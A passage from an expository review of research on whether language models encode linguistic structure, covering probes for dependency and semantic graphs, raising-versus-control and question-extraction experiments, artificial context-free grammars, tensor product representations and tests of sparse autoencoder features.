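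The arcs may also mean different things. Closeness between embeddings usually reflects similar use, so "dog" may be connected to "cat". A grammar connects "dog" to the category of nouns, or to "chased" in a particular sentence, but generally not to "cat".

Backus-Naur form is a poor substitute for LFG or HPSG. It is a notation for rewrite rules, such as `<sentence> ::= <noun phrase> <verb phrase>`. Such rules can approximate LFG's phrase trees, but they cannot represent the equations and PRED values that record who tries and who leaves.

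HPSG loses even more. Zamaraeva and colleagues describe the whole ERG, including its lexicon, as a hierarchy of types. The structure of a sentence is a complex graph in which different parts can share a value. Adding symbols could reproduce some of this. German noun phrases, for example, would need eight symbols to cover four cases in two numbers. But HPSG features can contain further structures of any size, so no finite list of symbols could cover them all. Basic categorial grammar loses the least because rewrite rules can produce the same strings, although richer versions can produce strings that those rules can't. Backus-Naur form could also describe the file format in which someone writes an HPSG grammar, but that would reveal little about English.

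A mismatch between two graphs doesn't show which is better. If the embedding graph connects "dog" to "leash" and the grammar doesn't, the connection reflects the two words occurring in the same texts, which no theory of syntax was meant to cover. Not every regularity a model learns from real text is a fact about grammar. To show that a model is better than a theory, a researcher would need a sentence on which the two make different predictions, and evidence from speakers that the model is right. The ERG's debatable entry for "fail" would be a good case to test.

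### Supplying the structure instead of looking for it

Other studies give a model the analyses and measure how much they help. In *Linguistic Frameworks Go Toe-to-Toe at Neuro-Symbolic Language Modeling*, Prange, Schneider and Kong (2022) combined GPT-2 with human-checked graphs of *Wall Street Journal* sentences. A second network predicted each word from the part of the graph that connects the word's position to earlier words, and they added this prediction to GPT-2's. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing among, so lower is better. GPT-2 alone, after training on the same news text, had a perplexity of 45.9.

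| Source of the graphs | Arcs between words only | With additional abstract nodes |
|---|---|---|
| ERG | DM: 31.4 | EDS: 24.7 |
| Prague treebank | PSD: 30.7 | PTG: 26.8 |
| Syntactic trees | UD: 32.7 | Penn Treebank phrases: 29.8 |

DM and EDS are 6.7 points apart, even though both come from the same ERG analyses. DM and its Prague counterpart PSD, which come from different linguistic traditions, are only 0.7 apart. The format of the graph matters more here than the theory behind it. Prange and colleagues explain that this setup ignores arcs from the target word to later words. Without those arcs, a graph with abstract nodes still has some structure above the word.

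When Prange and colleagues trained and tested the model on thoroughly shuffled graphs, perplexity returned to about its level without graphs, so the added parameters alone don't explain the gain. The researchers infer that GPT-2 had not yet encoded at least some of the linguistic structure.

But a model that had encoded all of it might still have improved. If $G$ is the graph, the most it can help with the word $w_k$ is the conditional information

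$$I(w_k; G \mid w_{<k}),$$

that is, what the graph reveals about the next word beyond what the earlier words already reveal. The annotators had read the whole sentence before choosing $G$. In "Numerous injuries were reported", the EDS graph tells the model, before it has seen "reported", that the missing word takes "injuries" as its second argument. Even a perfect reader of "Numerous injuries were" couldn't know that. Prange and colleagues acknowledge that their graphs contain knowledge "from the future".

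We can therefore infer little about what a model represents from whether a structure helps it. A structure can help because the model lacks it, because the model has it in a form it can't easily use, or because the graph reveals part of the answer. If a structure doesn't help, the model may already have it, or the structure may be irrelevant to the task.

In *GiLT*, Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) avoid revealing the answer by having the model build the graph itself. Before processing each new word, the model predicts that word's arcs to earlier words. It then uses properties of the growing graph, such as the distance between two words, to adjust how strongly each word attends to the others. They trained separate versions on DM, PSD, ordinary dependency trees and PAS graphs, which come from Enju, another HPSG system. An automatic parser produced the training graphs, which had no arc labels.

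| | Perplexity | SG tests | BLiMP sample | Arcs per sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No graph | 14.8 | 72.1 | 75.1 | – |
| Dependency trees | 15.5 | 72.3 | 76.1 | 24.2 |
| PAS | 15.0 | 75.7 | 73.0 | 24.6 |
| DM | 14.9 | 76.3 | 74.9 | 18.8 |
| PSD | 14.9 | 79.7 | 75.7 | 16.9 |

None of the graphs improved perplexity. The setups differ too much for a strict comparison, but this is what one would expect if much of the gain in the GPT-2 experiment came from information about later words. All three semantic graphs helped on the SG suites, which test whether a model's expectations follow grammatical rules. A larger model without graphs scored 71.8, so the extra parameters don't explain the improvement.

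The ranking of the schemes is much less secure. PSD scores highest on the SG tests, but plain trees score highest on BLiMP, where DM falls slightly below the model with no graph. Huang and colleagues point out that schemes with fewer arcs tended to do better, perhaps because the parser makes fewer errors on them. Their design choices matter about as much as the scheme. When they removed or simplified one of the properties that the PSD version takes from its graph, its SG score dropped by 2.0 to 5.9 points, compared with PSD's lead of 3.4 over DM.

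The ranking also depends on how help is measured. Abdou, González and colleagues (2021), in *Does injecting linguistic structure into language models lead to better alignment*, trained BERT's attention to follow UD, DM or UCCA (a scheme with roots in cognitive linguistics). They then measured how well they could predict the model's vectors from brain scans of people reading. On one set of scans, UD improved on ordinary BERT for seven of eight readers, DM for four and UCCA for none. A second set gave more mixed results.

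### Categories for single words

Categorial grammar is another kind of target. It puts most of the syntax into the category of each word, so once every word has its category, only a few analyses of the sentence remain. In Combinatory Categorial Grammar (CCG), "smile" has the category S\NP, which means it forms a sentence with a noun phrase to its left. *Exploring the Syntactic Abilities of RNNs with Multi-task Learning* (2017) contrasts this with "build", (S\NP)/NP, which first takes an object to its right, and "seem", (S\NP)/(S\NP), which first takes a verb phrase.

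Liu, Gardner and colleagues (2019) trained linear probes to predict these categories in *Linguistic Knowledge and Transferability of Contextual Representations*. With GloVe vectors, which are the same for a word in every context, the probe was right 71.6% of the time. With BERT-large it was right 94.3% of the time, close to the 94.7% of the best dedicated system without pretraining. With an early left-to-right model from OpenAI, it reached only 82.7%. That model was trained on less text than BERT, but it also had no access to the words that follow a verb like "started", and the verb's category depends on them.

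These scores are per word, so they are not directly comparable to the much lower 70.7 for DM on RoBERTa-base. If errors were independent, 94.3% per word would give a fully correct sequence for about 31% of 20-word sentences. CCG categories also do not distinguish raising from control. "Try" and "seem" have the same category because both combine with a verb phrase and a subject, and the difference in roles is part of their meanings.

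TAG's elementary trees would make a better target for that contrast, because "tried" and "seemed" have different trees. Probes that predict these trees seem to be rare, and there may be no published ones. Anyone building one would have to check that the grammar used to produce the labels gives the two verbs different trees, because a grammar extracted automatically from a treebank may not.

### Where the frameworks agree

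The schemes differ most in their conventions, such as whether "from" or "room" is the head, or how many role names to use. They differ much less in which content words they group together. UD and SUD mark the same subjects and objects in the sentence about the dog. Abdou and colleagues give an example from *Harry Potter* in which UD, DM and UCCA all attach "more than anything else" to "looking forward" rather than to "fly", although DM leaves out many of the words that the other two connect.

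These shared relations are the safest part of a reference, because a probe that finds them isn't just reproducing one framework's conventions. A researcher could score them separately. But many of them are subjects and objects in ordinary sentences, which a probe can often find from word order.

Raising and control are more useful here, because HPSG, LFG and TAG agree about Kim's roles in both sentences. Agreement between DM and EDS would add no evidence, because both come from the same ERG analysis. Agreement between the ERG and an LFG grammar that other linguists wrote is better evidence, especially where tests with weather sentences and idioms support it.

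## Sentence pairs that only a deep analysis tells apart

UD assigns the same distances between words to "Kim seemed to leave" (raising) and "Kim tried to leave" (control), so training a structural probe on those distances doesn't teach it to separate the two. Kennedy (2025), in *Evidence of Generative Syntax in Large Language Models*, used this weakness of dependency trees as a test. If the probe, with no further training, places "Kim" and "leave" further apart in one kind of sentence than in the other, the model's activations must differ in some way that isn't in the labels.

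In symbols, let $\bar d(u,v)$ be the probe's average squared distance between the words $u$ and $v$. The question is whether

$$\Delta(u,v) = \bar d_{\text{control}}(u,v) - \bar d_{\text{raising}}(u,v)$$

differs from zero. A probe that reproduced its labels perfectly would give exactly zero. A consistent difference can't come from the labels, but it needn't come from syntax either, since the verbs also differ in meaning and frequency. A result of zero would reveal little. Training keeps whatever helps to predict dependency distances, so the probe may have discarded the information about raising and control.

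### Raising against control

Kennedy combined six raising verbs (such as "seemed", "happened" and "tended") and six control verbs (such as "wanted", "hated" and "promised") with pronoun subjects, 61 embedded verbs and suitable objects. This gave 33,120 sentences like "They seemed to annoy him" and "They wanted to annoy him". The probes were trained on dependency trees from the Penn Treebank, in which the two constructions also look the same. Kennedy tested eight models: two sizes each of BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and Qwen2.5 (0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters). For each model, Kennedy used the layer that best recovered ordinary trees.

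The prediction came from generative syntax, the tradition that Noam Chomsky founded. In this tradition, a control verb takes a larger complement than a raising verb, with an extra layer of structure at the top. The subject should therefore be further from every word in the complement when the main verb is a control verb than when it is a raising verb. The distance between the embedded verb and its object should be the same with both kinds of verb.

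| Words | Distance in the dependency tree | Probe, control | Probe, raising |
|---|---|---|---|
| They – annoy | 2 | 2.04 | 1.82 |
| They – to | 3 | 2.86 | 2.74 |
| They – him | 3 | 2.98 | 2.76 |
| annoy – him | 1 | 1.50 | 1.50 |

The differences for "annoy" and "him" were significant in every model except the larger GPT-2, where they were marginal. For "to", only RoBERTa-large and the larger Qwen model showed a significant difference. This is odd because "to" is also inside the complement, so a larger complement should move it further from the subject too. Kennedy knows of no theory that would make "to" an exception, and suggests that a word with almost no meaning may carry structure differently.

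Some of the trouble with "to" may come from the data selection. Kennedy dropped a word pair whenever the tree rebuilt from the probe's distances was wrong at that point. For "They" and "to", this removed about 15% of the raising sentences and 10% of the control sentences. If the dropped pairs had unusual distances, the small difference of 0.12 could be partly an artefact. For "They" and "annoy", the losses were 6% and 4%, and the difference in distance is almost twice as large.

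HPSG and LFG have no larger complement for control verbs, so complement size can't explain the differences in those grammars. DM has a direct arc from "annoy" to "They" in both sentences, and its distances are the same in both for every word pair in the table that it covers (it has no arcs for "to"). In TAG's derivation trees, the subject is one step from "annoy" with "seemed" but two steps with "wanted", and the object is one step further in each case. TAG therefore predicts the direction of both clear differences without using a larger complement. HPSG could also explain the shorter distance after "seemed", since raising verbs share the whole subject with the infinitive and control verbs share only an index, but it doesn't specify how sharing should translate into distance.

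None of this rules out an explanation based on word meaning. Wanting and hating are attitudes, whereas the raising verbs concern appearances, timing or tendencies. Kennedy accepts that the extra role control verbs assign might be responsible, and considers that an equally interesting finding. But a probe might also respond to attitudes in general. Verbs with both uses would help test this. "Threatened" is a raising verb in "The storm threatened to destroy the house" and a control verb in "The gang threatened to destroy the house", so the main verb stays the same, though the subject has to change.

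### What did she see him eat?

*Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* (Chen and Chin, 2026) applied the same design to newer and larger models. It compared three kinds of question. In bare questions, the second verb has neither "to" nor a tense, as in "What did she see him eat?" Infinitival questions add "to", as in "What did she expect him to eat?" In finite questions, the second verb has its own tense, as in "What did she think he ate?"

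Chen and Chin built 1,000 such triples from a small vocabulary, with 20 embedded verbs and several main verbs of each kind. The 13 models come from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, have 1 to 27 billion parameters, and were not trained as chatbots. For every layer of every model, Chen and Chin trained a probe on the UD English Web Treebank and used it to measure the distance between "him" and "eat" and the distance between "what" and "him" in the questions. The bare question was the baseline.

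In all 13 models, "he" and "ate" were closer together in the finite question than "him" and "eat" in the bare one at most layers. In the infinitival question, "him" and "eat" were further apart than in the bare one. These differences were typically between 0.08 and 0.31, on a baseline of roughly 2 to 3. The distance from "what" to the pronoun was longest in the finite question in every model. Compared with the bare question, the infinitival question had a slightly longer distance in ten models and an almost unchanged or slightly shorter one in three.

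Chen and Chin explain this with phases, which come from Minimalism, the current version of Chomsky's theory. In Minimalism, a sentence is built in stages called phases, and once a phase is complete, later steps can reach only its outer edge. "What" starts as the object of "eat" and moves to the front, crossing one phase boundary in the bare question, two in the infinitival and three in the finite. This gives the order of the distances between "what" and "him". For "him" and "eat", Chen and Chin also assume that a model represents words in the same completed phase as closer together, which they call phase-internal cohesion. A phase boundary separates these two words in both the infinitival and the finite question, but in the finite question the whole embedded clause is a phase that contains them both. The effect of sharing that phase is supposed to outweigh the effect of the boundary. Phase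 theory doesn't determine which effect is stronger, so the account could also have fit a longer distance in the finite question. Chen and Chin call it one possible account.

Chen and Chin also checked whether the meaning of the main verb explained the difference, by using "expect" in both the finite question ("What did she expect he ate?") and the infinitival one. The infinitival distance was still longer than the finite one in all 13 models, by 0.19 to 0.39. But the finite distance, which had been shorter than the bare baseline in every model, was now typically a little longer in four of them. The difference between finite and infinitival questions is therefore secure, but the reversal of sign around the bare baseline, which Chen and Chin treat as their main finding, depends partly on the choice of verbs.

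### Are the UD distances really equal?

The argument also requires UD to assign the same distances in all three questions. Chen and Chin assume one arc between "him" and "eat" in each. However, UD's *Complex Clauses* guidelines make "Fred" an object of "wanted" in "Sue wanted Fred to accept the job" and "us" an object of "let" in "Please let us know". Similarly, the first example on UD's *xcomp* page, "We expect them to change their minds", makes "them" the object of "expect". UD justifies this kind of analysis by the pronoun's form ("her", not "she") and because the pronoun can become the subject of a passive.

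Under these guidelines, "him" is two arcs from "eat" in the infinitival question and in bare questions with "let", but "he" is one arc from "ate". The guidelines give no example with "see" or "watch". Chen and Chin mention this analysis in a footnote and reply that only equality across conditions matters. But the analysis doesn't apply to finite clauses, so the distances differ across conditions.

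Chen and Chin's automatic check didn't catch the problem. They parsed all 3,000 questions with spaCy, a standard software package, and found equal distances between "him" and "eat" in 98.8% of the triples. But spaCy uses an older, Stanford-style scheme, which can differ from UD on this point. Georgetown University's GUCorpling annotation wiki has a similar case. In "John called Mary a saint", its *stanford dependencies* guideline makes "Mary" the subject of a small clause, while the UD version makes it a direct object. Chen and Chin even removed "convince" and "require" from their list because spaCy attached the noun phrase to the main verb, which is how UD treats "expect" and "want".

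If the treebank follows the guidelines, the labels themselves could explain why "he" and "ate" are closer together. They can't explain why "what" was farther from "he" than from "him" in every model, because in the labels "what" would be two arcs from "he" and three from "him".

### A pronoun in two clauses

HPSG and LFG don't use phases. Like UD, they generally treat "him" as an object of "expect" or "see", but they also make it the subject of "eat". "Him" therefore belongs to both clauses in the bare and infinitival questions, while "he" belongs only to the embedded clause. "What" belongs to both clauses in all three questions, because it is at the front of the main clause and is the object of the embedded verb.

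A crude measure is enough to see what follows from this. Let $C(w)$ be the set of clauses to which the word $w$ belongs, and count the clauses that contain one word but not the other:

$$D(u,v) = |C(u) \setminus C(v)| + |C(v) \setminus C(u)|.$$

The distance between "him" and "eat" is 1, because "him" is also in the main clause and "eat" is not. The distance between "he" and "ate" is 0. The distance from "what" is 0 to "him" and 1 to "he". Neither HPSG nor LFG defines such a measure, but its predictions can be compared with the others. Each entry below is a change relative to the bare question.

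| | him–eat, finite | him–eat, infinitival | what–him, finite | what–him, infinitival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UD guidelines | shorter | same | shorter | same |
| Number of words in between | same | longer | same | same |
| Pronoun in two clauses | shorter | same | longer | same |
| Phases with cohesion | shorter | longer | longer | longer |
| Measured | shorter in all 13 | longer in all 13 | longer in all 13 | longer in 10, flat or slightly shorter in 3 |

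One fact about the pronoun thus predicts both finite results, with their opposite signs. It leaves unexplained why "him" is further from "eat" in "expect him to eat" than in "see him eat". The phase account covers that as well, at the price of its extra assumption. (Neither account predicts the four models in which the finite distance with "expect" exceeded the baseline.)

The simplest candidate for the missing piece is the word "to", which stands between "him" and "eat" only in the infinitival question. Another possibility is that "him" may be less fully an object after "see", which would place the bare question between the other two. "He was expected to eat" is fine, but "He was seen eat" is not, and Honda (2013), in *On the Passivizability of Perception and Causative Verbs*, discusses why verbs like "see" and "make" resist this passive. But "want" resists it too ("He was wanted to eat"),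 so on this explanation it should behave like "see" and not like "expect". Chen and Chin found similar distances for "expect" and for "want", "allow" and "need" taken together, but give no separate figure for "want".

### Swapping the verb inside the model

The finite question differs from the infinitival one in having "he" for "him", "ate" for "eat", and no "to". To remove these differences, Chen and Chin kept the text fixed and changed only the activation at the main verb. For example, they ran a model on "What did she expect him to eat?" but replaced the early-layer activation at "expect" with the one at "think" from the matching finite question. Then they measured the two distances again in later layers.

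The phase account predicts that swapping in "think" will increase the distance between "what" and "him" and reduce the distance between "him" and "eat", and that the reverse swap will do the opposite. All four changes had the predicted sign in 8 of the 13 models, and in three more, one direction of the swap had the predicted effect. Most changes were between 0.2 and 0.6. Swapping in another verb of the same kind, such as "want" for "expect", changed the distances by at most 0.17, and by less than 0.1 in most models.

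Eight of 13 models would be unlikely to fit the whole pattern by chance. If each distance were equally likely to move either way, and the reverse swap always gave the opposite sign, a model would fit the pattern a quarter of the time. Eight or more of 13 independent models would do so less than 1% of the time, though models from the same family are not really independent. The failures are also clear. In Gemma-3-1B and Qwen2.5-7B, "what" and "him" moved the wrong way in both directions of the swap, by 0.20 to 0.29, and Chen and Chin have no explanation for why particular models depart from the pattern.

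The swap shows that the main verb affects how the model represents the words after it, even when those words stay the same. It doesn't favour an explanation based on phases over one in which the pronoun belongs to two clauses. "Think" doesn't take an object like "him", so swapping it in should weaken the pronoun's tie to the main clause, and the two-clause explanation therefore predicts both changes too. Chen and Chin argue that the two distances can change in opposite directions only if the model has structure specific to each word pair. But both distances involve "him", and these models read from left to right, so changing the main verb can't affect the vector for "what". A single shift in the vector for "him", away from "what" and towards "eat", could therefore increase one distance and reduce the other.

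Replacing "expect" with "see" in "What did she expect him to eat?" would distinguish the two accounts, but Chen and Chin didn't try it. If phases cause the longer distance in the infinitival question, the swap should bring "him" and "eat" closer together. If "to" causes it, the distance should barely change, because "to" is still there.

### The pull of nearby words

There is good reason to suspect that the word "to" itself affects the probes. *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* included tests on 80,000 artificial sentences built to separate structure from word order. In sentences like "The mouse quickly and silently moves", where adverbs separate the subject from its verb but no other word could be the subject, the probes' accuracy on the subject–verb arc fell by about 40 percentage points once the two words were three positions apart.

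The probes did worse when another noun came between the subject and the verb. In sentences like "The mouse by the cat moves", they tended to link the verb to "cat" as well as "mouse", and wrong analyses outnumbered correct ones. They made more mistakes when the two nouns agreed in number, and when the verb had the wrong form for its subject. One likely cause is that most arcs in the training data join neighbouring words, so the probes learn that neighbours are probably linked. The probes still recovered far more structure than the raw activations or a rule that links neighbouring words.

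These tests scored which arcs a probe chose, so they don't show how much an extra word adds to a measured distance, but they do show which comparisons are at risk. Kennedy's sentences have the same words in the same positions apart from the main verb, so a preference for neighbours can't produce the difference between raising and control. The bare and finite questions are also matched in length. Only the infinitival question has an extra word between the pronoun and the verb, and the pronoun's place in two clauses doesn't explain that question's longer distance. Adding an adverb to the bare question ("What did she see him quickly eat?") would give it the same spacing as the infinitival one.

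### Taking the predictions from MRS

Both studies took their predictions from generative syntax rather than from a deep grammar's output, but the design would work just as well with predictions from the ERG. A researcher would look for sentences with the same UD tree and different roles in MRS, have a person confirm the ERG's analyses, and convert them to DM. The distances in the DM graph then predict which word pairs should differ and in which direction. The researcher should write down these predictions, including the pairs that should show no difference, before running the probe.

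| Sentences | Words | UD distance, both | DM distances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim seemed / tried to leave | Kim – main verb | 1 | 2 / 1 |
| | Kim – leave | 2 | 1 / 1 |
| Sue expected / persuaded Fred to accept | Fred – main verb | 1 | 2 / 1 |
| | Fred – accept | 2 | 1 / 1 |
| Kim promised / persuaded Lee to leave | Kim – leave | 2 | 1 / 2 |
| | Lee – leave | 2 | 2 / 1 |

The second contrast is the object version of the first. Fred has a role in the persuading but not in the expecting. In the "expect" sentence, his only role is in the accepting. An older version of the Universal Dependencies (UD) guidelines, also titled *Complex Clauses*, shows the "persuaded" sentence with the same tree shape that UD gives to "expect".

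In both contrasts, however, DM predicts a difference only for the main verb, which is the word that changes. If "tried" is closer to "Kim" than "seemed" is, the cause may be something about the word "tried" that is unrelated to roles. A researcher would need many verbs of each kind to average this out.

"Promised" and "persuaded" avoid that problem. If Kim promised Lee to leave, Kim is the one who leaves, but if Kim persuaded Lee to leave, Lee is. "Kim", "Lee" and "leave" are in the same positions in both sentences, yet between the two sentences the distance from "leave" to "Kim" and the distance from "leave" to "Lee" should change in opposite directions. A probe that preferred the nearest noun would favour Lee in both. However, "promise" is almost the only common English verb that works this way, and some speakers find "promised Lee to leave" awkward.

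Chen and Chin's swap would suit this contrast well. With the text fixed at "Kim promised Lee to leave", inserting the activation for "persuaded" should move "leave" away from Kim and towards Lee. A single shift of one vector could again produce both changes, but that would be no objection here, because the ERG's two analyses predict a change in who leaves.

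## Tests in which the structure is fixed in advance

The prediction about "promised" and "persuaded" depends on the ERG being right about both verbs. It probably is, but every grammar of English contains some mistakes. Researchers can avoid this by writing a grammar first and generating the text from it. They then know the structure of every sentence, so if a probe's output differs from the reference, the probe's output is wrong.

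### Hidden symbols in an artificial language

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained transformers, the type of network behind GPT-2 and most chatbots, on artificial languages generated by context-free grammars. Each rule in these grammars replaces one symbol with a sequence of others, regardless of the symbols around it. Their hardest grammars start from a single root symbol and apply six rounds of rules. Each level below the root uses three distinct symbols, and each symbol becomes two or three symbols from the next level. The text contains only the lowest-level symbols, the digits 1, 2 and 3.

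One of these grammars includes the rules 9 → 3 3 and 8 → 3 3 1. A reader who sees 3 3 1 therefore can't tell whether all three digits form an 8, or whether 3 3 forms a 9 and the 1 starts another phrase. A typical string has about 250 digits, and analysing it normally requires dynamic programming, which works out what each short stretch could be, stores the answers and combines them to analyse longer stretches.

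The networks had 86 million parameters and learned only to predict the next digit, from 4.9 billion digits of text. Allen-Zhu and Li then trained a linear probe to name the hidden symbol above each digit at every level. The probe combined activations from the whole string, because the digits to the left can't identify a phrase that has only just begun. These are its accuracies, in percent, for the hardest grammar:

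| Level of the hidden symbol | GPT-2 | GPT-2 with relative positions | Fixed, uniform attention | DeBERTa | Untrained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just above the digits | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 71.3 |
| Second | 97.6 | 97.5 | 98.2 | 99.6 | 49.9 |
| Third | 94.3 | 94.8 | 95.8 | 96.3 | 44.6 |
| Fourth | 88.4 | 92.9 | 93.2 | 84.0 | 59.1 |
| Just below the root | 85.9 | 93.5 | 93.5 | 77.5 | 68.6 |

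Even on the untrained network, the probe scores 69% just below the root, whereas guessing among the three symbols at that level would score about 33%. The trained networks score 9 to 25 points higher than the untrained one there. The original GPT-2 design scores lower than its variants near the root, but it also generates fewer valid strings in this language, so its lower scores probably reflect incomplete learning rather than a weak probe. Allen-Zhu and Li trained each network only once, so small differences between columns may be due to chance.

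The GPT-style networks store a phrase's symbol at its last digit, where a probe that reads only that digit and its neighbours can find it. DeBERTa, a relative of BERT that learns by filling in masked words, doesn't store the higher symbols there. For English, the GPT result suggests probing left-to-right models at the last word of a phrase. Dependency schemes like DM attach roles to head words, such as "actor" in "the actor from Spain". But a left-to-right model processes "actor" before "from Spain", so it may represent the whole phrase only at "Spain".

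Allen-Zhu and Li also examined attention, after subtracting the average for each distance between digits. The ends of phrases attended especially strongly to the ends of neighbouring phrases, which dynamic programming would need in order to join the two. They conclude that the networks largely mimic dynamic programming. But the probe does equally well on one variant in the table whose attention heads just average over a fixed number of preceding digits, and so can't select phrase ends. Recovering the hidden symbols therefore doesn't show that a network reached them by dynamic programming.

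### How a network could find symbols that nobody labelled

Parley, Cagnetta and Wyart (2026), in *Deep Networks Learn to Parse Uniform-Depth Context-Free Languages from Local Statistics*, propose a mechanism by which deep networks learn to parse. Pairs of neighbouring symbols that come from the same hidden symbol have the same statistical relation to the rest of the sentence. A learner can group such pairs, treat each group as a new symbol, and repeat this one level up. This resembles the distributional analysis that Müller describes.

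Their theory also predicts how many training sentences a deep network needs. For a grammar with $L$ levels of rules and $v$ symbols per level, where each symbol has $m_2$ rules that produce pairs and $m_3$ that produce triples, and produces a pair with probability $p_2$, the number grows as

$$P^* \simeq \left(\frac{p_2^2}{2}\right)^{1-L} v\, m_3\, m_2^{L-1}.$$

With one pair rule and $v$ triple rules per symbol, the number of sentences required is proportional to $v^2$, so doubling the number of symbols requires four times as many sentences. In a denser three-level grammar that uses a quarter of all possible pairs and triples, it is proportional to $v^5$, so doubling the symbols requires 32 times as many. Convolutional networks matched both predictions. Transformers matched the first, but Parley and colleagues report no transformer test of the second.

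The networks in these experiments had an easier task than a language model, because they received the correct top-level symbol with every training sentence. The grammars also had the same depth everywhere. Parley and colleagues prove that their learning procedure works, but they only conjecture that networks do something similar. If they do, a network should learn a distinction easily when it strongly affects which words occur together, and slowly when the effect is weak. Sentences like "It seems to rain" help identify raising verbs, but they make up a small part of ordinary text.

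Researchers who know the grammar still can't tell from it how a network will store it. Schulz, Mitropolsky and Poggio (2025), in *Unraveling Syntax*, prove that a model's error on a whole grammar is the sum of its errors on the parts that generate each kind of phrase. Their small transformers improved on all the parts at once, whereas children master simple structures first. When they trained models on one part before the rest, the models' internal representations reflected the grammar's structure more closely, but final performance improved only in models that were tiny relative to the grammar. Two networks can therefore predict a language about equally well even when one represents its grammar more closely, so a poor match to the grammar doesn't prove that a network learned the language poorly.

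*Context-Free Recognition with Transformers* (2026) proves that transformers can in principle recognise any context-free language if their depth grows with the logarithm of the sentence length and the input includes enough blank padding. Unambiguous grammars need less padding. The proof doesn't show that training would produce such a network.

### Words bound to roles

The hidden symbols in these grammars stand for phrases, not for who did what to whom. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, come closer to roles. They test whether activations have the form of a tensor product representation, a scheme that Paul Smolensky developed in the late 1980s. It stores a sentence as a set of bindings, each of which joins a filler (a word) to a role (a place in the structure). For "the actor will see the chef", the representation is

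$$T = f_{\text{actor}} \otimes r_{\text{subject}} + f_{\text{see}} \otimes r_{\text{verb}} + f_{\text{chef}} \otimes r_{\text{object}}.$$

The symbol ⊗ means that every number in the first vector multiplies every number in the second, which produces a table. Suppose the three roles are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and the words are actor = (2, 1), see = (0, 3) and chef = (1, 4). Then

$$T = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 3 & 4 \end{pmatrix}.$$

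Each column contains the filler of one role, so the first column gives the subject. If the actor and the chef swap places, so do the first and third columns. Adding the three word vectors would give (3, 8) for both sentences and lose the difference. Even when roles don't have their own columns, a linear operation called unbinding can recover each filler, as long as no role vector is a linear combination of the others.

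Zhang and McCoy combined 77 occupations and five verbs into 29,645 sentences of this form. They then trained the word vectors, the role vectors and a linear map $W$ so that $W\,\mathrm{vec}(T) + b$ came as close as possible to each model's activation, where $\mathrm{vec}(T)$ is the table written out as one long vector. They measured the fit on unseen sentences with $R^2$, the share of the variation in the activations that the formula reproduces. It was 0.90 to 0.94 for three embedding models, which turn a sentence into one vector for uses such as search. For three language models, with activations taken at the full stop, it was 0.71 (Qwen3-8B), 0.64 (OLMo-2-13B) and 0.74 (GPT-OSS-20B).

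These figures show that the contributions of subject, verb and object largely add up, but they don't yet show that "actor" as subject and "actor" as object have anything in common. For a word $f$ in role $r$, the formula contributes $M_r f$, where the matrix $M_r$ depends on the role. The role vectors have four dimensions for three roles, so training can set each $M_r$ independently. The word vectors have at least 128 dimensions for 82 words, so the same word can have unrelated vectors in different roles. A list of 159 vectors, one for each word-role pair, could therefore fit equally well.

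In a second experiment, Zhang and McCoy excluded seven nouns from subject position and seven others from object position during training. The average $R^2$ was 0.95 on sentences with the excluded noun-role pairs, compared with 0.97 on sentences without them. The formula could therefore predict a noun in a role excluded from its training, which a plain list couldn't do. They report this test only for the embedding models.

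When the answer is known, researchers can also tell whether a probe has missed something. In their experiments with digits, Zhang and McCoy trained small recurrent networks to copy or reverse sequences of six tokens, and all of them did so perfectly. Yet for one type of network, the GRU, a linear probe applied before the reversal identified the first token of the sequence only 59% of the time, although the network must have stored that token to produce it later. When Zhang and McCoy replaced the network's state with the tensor product formula's approximation, the network still reversed 99.96% of the sequences correctly. The linear probe that found about 70% of the DM arcs in RoBERTa could have missed structure in the same way, but there is no perfect result for natural text to compare it with.

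### Scoring SAE features against an answer key

Every sentence about the actor and the chef contains three known word-role pairs, so Zhang and McCoy could also check the features of sparse autoencoders (SAEs). For each feature, they calculated the probability that it is stronger on a sentence with its pair than on one without it. Guessing would score 50%. They compared three kinds of SAE. The first, an ordinary top-k SAE, keeps only the strongest features for each input. It learns without labels, so they afterwards assigned each feature the pair it fitted best in the training data. They trained the second with the correct pairs as labels and calculated the third directly from the tensor product formula.

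| | Ordinary (top-k) | With labels | From the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT | 72.5% | 100.0% | 99.8% |
| EmbeddingGemma | 92.6% | 97.3% | 100.0% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 80.8% | 99.4% | 99.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 94.1% | 99.8% | 94.9% |
| OLMo-2-13B | 94.0% | 99.9% | 99.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 97.9% | 99.5% | 99.9% |

Zhang and McCoy's test seems to be the closest published check of SAE features against predicate-argument structure. The last two columns show that these models have directions that separate the pairs. But a researcher studying ordinary text has no labels, so the first column matters most, and its scores are probably too high. For the language models, Zhang and McCoy chose the SAE settings that scored best on a validation set, so the labels influenced a supposedly unsupervised result. They chose the settings for the embedding models by sparsity and reconstruction, and two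 of those three scores are much lower.

The average is also over features, not pairs, so an SAE could score well with fifty features for the verb "see" and none for "actor" as subject. Moreover, each noun is the subject of only one sentence in 77. A feature that is active on 90% of the sentences with its pair and 5% of the others would score above 90% on this measure, but only about one in five of the sentences that activate it would contain the pair.

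### Whether SAE features are recoverable and faithful

Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, surveyed 138 studies of SAEs. They argue that much of the disagreement about SAEs comes from mixing up four questions: whether an SAE recovers the true features, whether people can describe them, whether the model uses them, and whether they are useful for a task. Good results on one question don't guarantee good results on another.

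Researchers can test recovery directly only when they know the features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial activations of 100 dimensions from 3,200 known features, with about 20 active at a time. When some features were much more frequent than others, as in real text, three of four SAE designs recovered only 7 to 9% of the features, although they reproduced 71% of the variation in the activations. The top-k design recovered 43%. Almost all the recovered features were among the most frequent. When all the features were equally frequent, the top-k design recovered 99.9%. However, its recovery depends on how many features it is set to keep per input, and nobody knows the right number for a real model. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite another artificial test in which its recovery fell from 98% to 23% when this number rose from 20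 to 50.

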